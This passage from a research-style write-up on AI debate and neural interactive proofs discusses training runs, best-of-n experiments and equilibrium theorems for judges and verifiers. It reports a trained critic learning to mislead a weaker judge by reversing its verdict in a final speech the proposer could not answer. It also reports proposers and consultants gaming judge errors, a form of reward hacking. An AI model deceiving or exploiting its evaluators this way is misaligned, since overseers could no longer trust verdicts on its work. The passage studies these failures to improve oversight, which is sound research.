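An unrestrained critic can learn to mislead the judge, as it did in other training runs from 2026 that Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work. In these runs, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters proposed and criticized solutions to competition problems, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B judged them. The proposer became more accurate in debate than in consultancy, but the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. When the critic spoke twice, it learned to call a solution correct at first and then wrong in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer answer. There was only one run per protocol, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

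The proposer could still improve because its reward depends on how much more often the judge accepts right answers than wrong ones. If the judge accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, a right answer still has four times the expected reward. In proof-system terms, training a consultant threatens soundness because the consultant can learn to get false claims accepted, while training a critic threatens completeness because the critic can learn to get true claims rejected.

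In a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie. They plan to keep only Alice's first answer after training, so Bob has done his job if that answer is correct and aligned. This is a reasonable aim for training, but it is weaker than what the theorems guarantee. Anyone who wants to use the judge's verdict on a particular answer also needs the judge to accept true claims.

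### Does the critic need training too?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used a substitute for training that needs less compute. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each one, and a weaker model scored every pair. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the proposer picked the best of *n* solutions and the critic the best of *m* critiques. If all 50 solutions have different scores, the best of *n* random draws is the one ranked *r* from the bottom with probability (*r*/50)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/50)ⁿ. With ten draws, the top solution is picked 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single draw.

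On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone increased the judge's approval of the proposer but made the proposer less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. Debate also worked better than giving the proposer an equal amount of extra thinking, both on programming problems and on visual puzzles. But picking the critic's best critiques made no measurable difference. The experiment covered only 28 questions, and the estimates became noisier as selection increased, so a small benefit could have gone undetected.

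Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary runs, where critics that didn't train alongside Alice gave results similar to the baseline or worse. The difference may come from how long the proposer has to adapt. Picking the best of a few dozen solutions can't teach the model a new strategy, but over a long training run Alice can learn what a fixed critic misses and might exploit it, as it would a judge's mistakes.

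### Training the verifier as well

In the language-model experiments just described, the advocates learned during the game while the judge stayed fixed. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, train the verifier too, and ask when training produces a valid proof system. Let *E*₁ be the verifier's highest chance of error on any true claim and *E*₀ its highest chance of error on any false claim. In their game where the verifier questions a single prover, the verifier tries to minimize *E*₁ + *E*₀. The prover's objective is to have the verifier accept every claim, so it tries to minimize *E*₁ − *E*₀.

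The order of play matters. In a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium, the verifier commits first, choosing the strategy that does best against the prover's best response. *E*₁ is then the completeness error and *E*₀ the soundness error. A proof system is valid only if the two add up to less than 1, which rules out a verifier who accepts everything (*E*₁ = 0, *E*₀ = 1). Hammond and Adam-Day prove that, for any problem with a valid proof system, a prover and verifier form one if and only if they are approximately at such an equilibrium. The same holds for two separated provers if the equilibrium allows them to agree on a joint plan beforehand.

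Ordinary training falls short of this in two ways. First, it minimizes average error, so a verifier that always accepts one particular false claim out of a million looks almost perfect, although its *E*₀ is 1. Second, updating the prover and verifier together doesn't ensure that the verifier is prepared for the prover's best response. Hammond and Adam-Day show that in an earlier one-message game, an equilibrium may not be a valid proof, and vice versa.

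Two experiments compared these protocols. In the first, verifiers had to decide whether two networks of about ten nodes were identical apart from labelling. Verifiers who could question one prover learned to answer almost perfectly, while those who read a single message, heard a debate or questioned two provers gained little. The task favours questioning one prover, because the verifier can pick a random node in one network and ask for the matching node in the other.

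In the second, GPT-4o-mini was the verifier and had to decide whether a Python program met its specification, with GPT-4o as the provers. Half the programs contained a small bug. All the protocols improved on a verifier trained alone, and the largest gains, about 11%, came from questioning one prover or two separated provers. The researchers also ran each test ten times and counted the programs on which the verifier was wrong every time. A verifier that guessed would be wrong ten times in a row on about one program in a thousand, so this measure picks out systematic errors. The protocol with two separated provers had the fewest of them.

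These rankings depended on how the verifier learned. When the researchers replaced some of its verdicts with the correct ones during training, the lone verifier became much more accurate, and debate did particularly well on the systematic errors. Neither experiment used the worst-case training methods the theorem requires, so its guarantee doesn't apply to the trained verifiers. But the results show that a single prover can rival or beat debate when the verifier learns to ask questions, as the equality of the two classes would suggest.

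### Checking power or protection from exploits?

Debate's benefit under optimization has two explanations. One is the checking power in the theorems, where the opponent points to a flaw that the judge can verify but couldn't have found. The other is that the opponent makes the judge's errors harder to exploit, so Alice earns more by solving problems than by finding those errors. The two overlap, since exposing a false claim also makes it a poor way to earn reward. They differ for a judge without exploitable errors, who would still benefit from checking power on questions too large to check alone but would not need protection from exploits.

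So far the evidence favours the second explanation. In the image experiment, the ensemble did almost as well as debate with a judge that hadn't been trained on selected evidence, and debate's advantage disappeared once the judge had been. In the story experiment, replies contributed little, and consultants learned tricks that worked mainly on one judge. Kenton and colleagues found more signs of checking, in that Bob raised valid objections and an extra round helped a weaker judge, but they say they don't understand why debate keeps the judge reliable.

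None of these experiments was a good test of checking power, however. In the mathematics runs, the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, regardless of whether her reasoning was sound. Pointing out a flaw in her reasoning, as Bob could, didn't settle that, so the judge might still have had to solve the problem. A critic trained on true answers learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth.

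A better test would use programs that are wrong on only a few inputs. Making those inputs rarer wouldn't be enough to distinguish between the explanations, because a rarer flaw is also easier for a consultant to explain away. The test also needs a safeguard that adds no new arguments, like the ensemble used for images. Researchers could train one proposer against a single judge, a second against the average verdict of several different judges, and a third against a judge who also hears a critic. In each case, an external program would run any input that a judge or critic named, so nobody could persuade the judge to reject the result. *RLAC* (2025) already trains language models similarly, using a critic that names one requirement and an outside tool that checks whether the answer meets it.

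If debate mainly protects the judge from exploits, the second and third proposers should be about equally accurate, however rare the failing inputs are. If it adds checking power, the third proposer's advantage in accuracy should grow as those inputs become rarer, because averaging doesn't help when no judge tries the input that fails.
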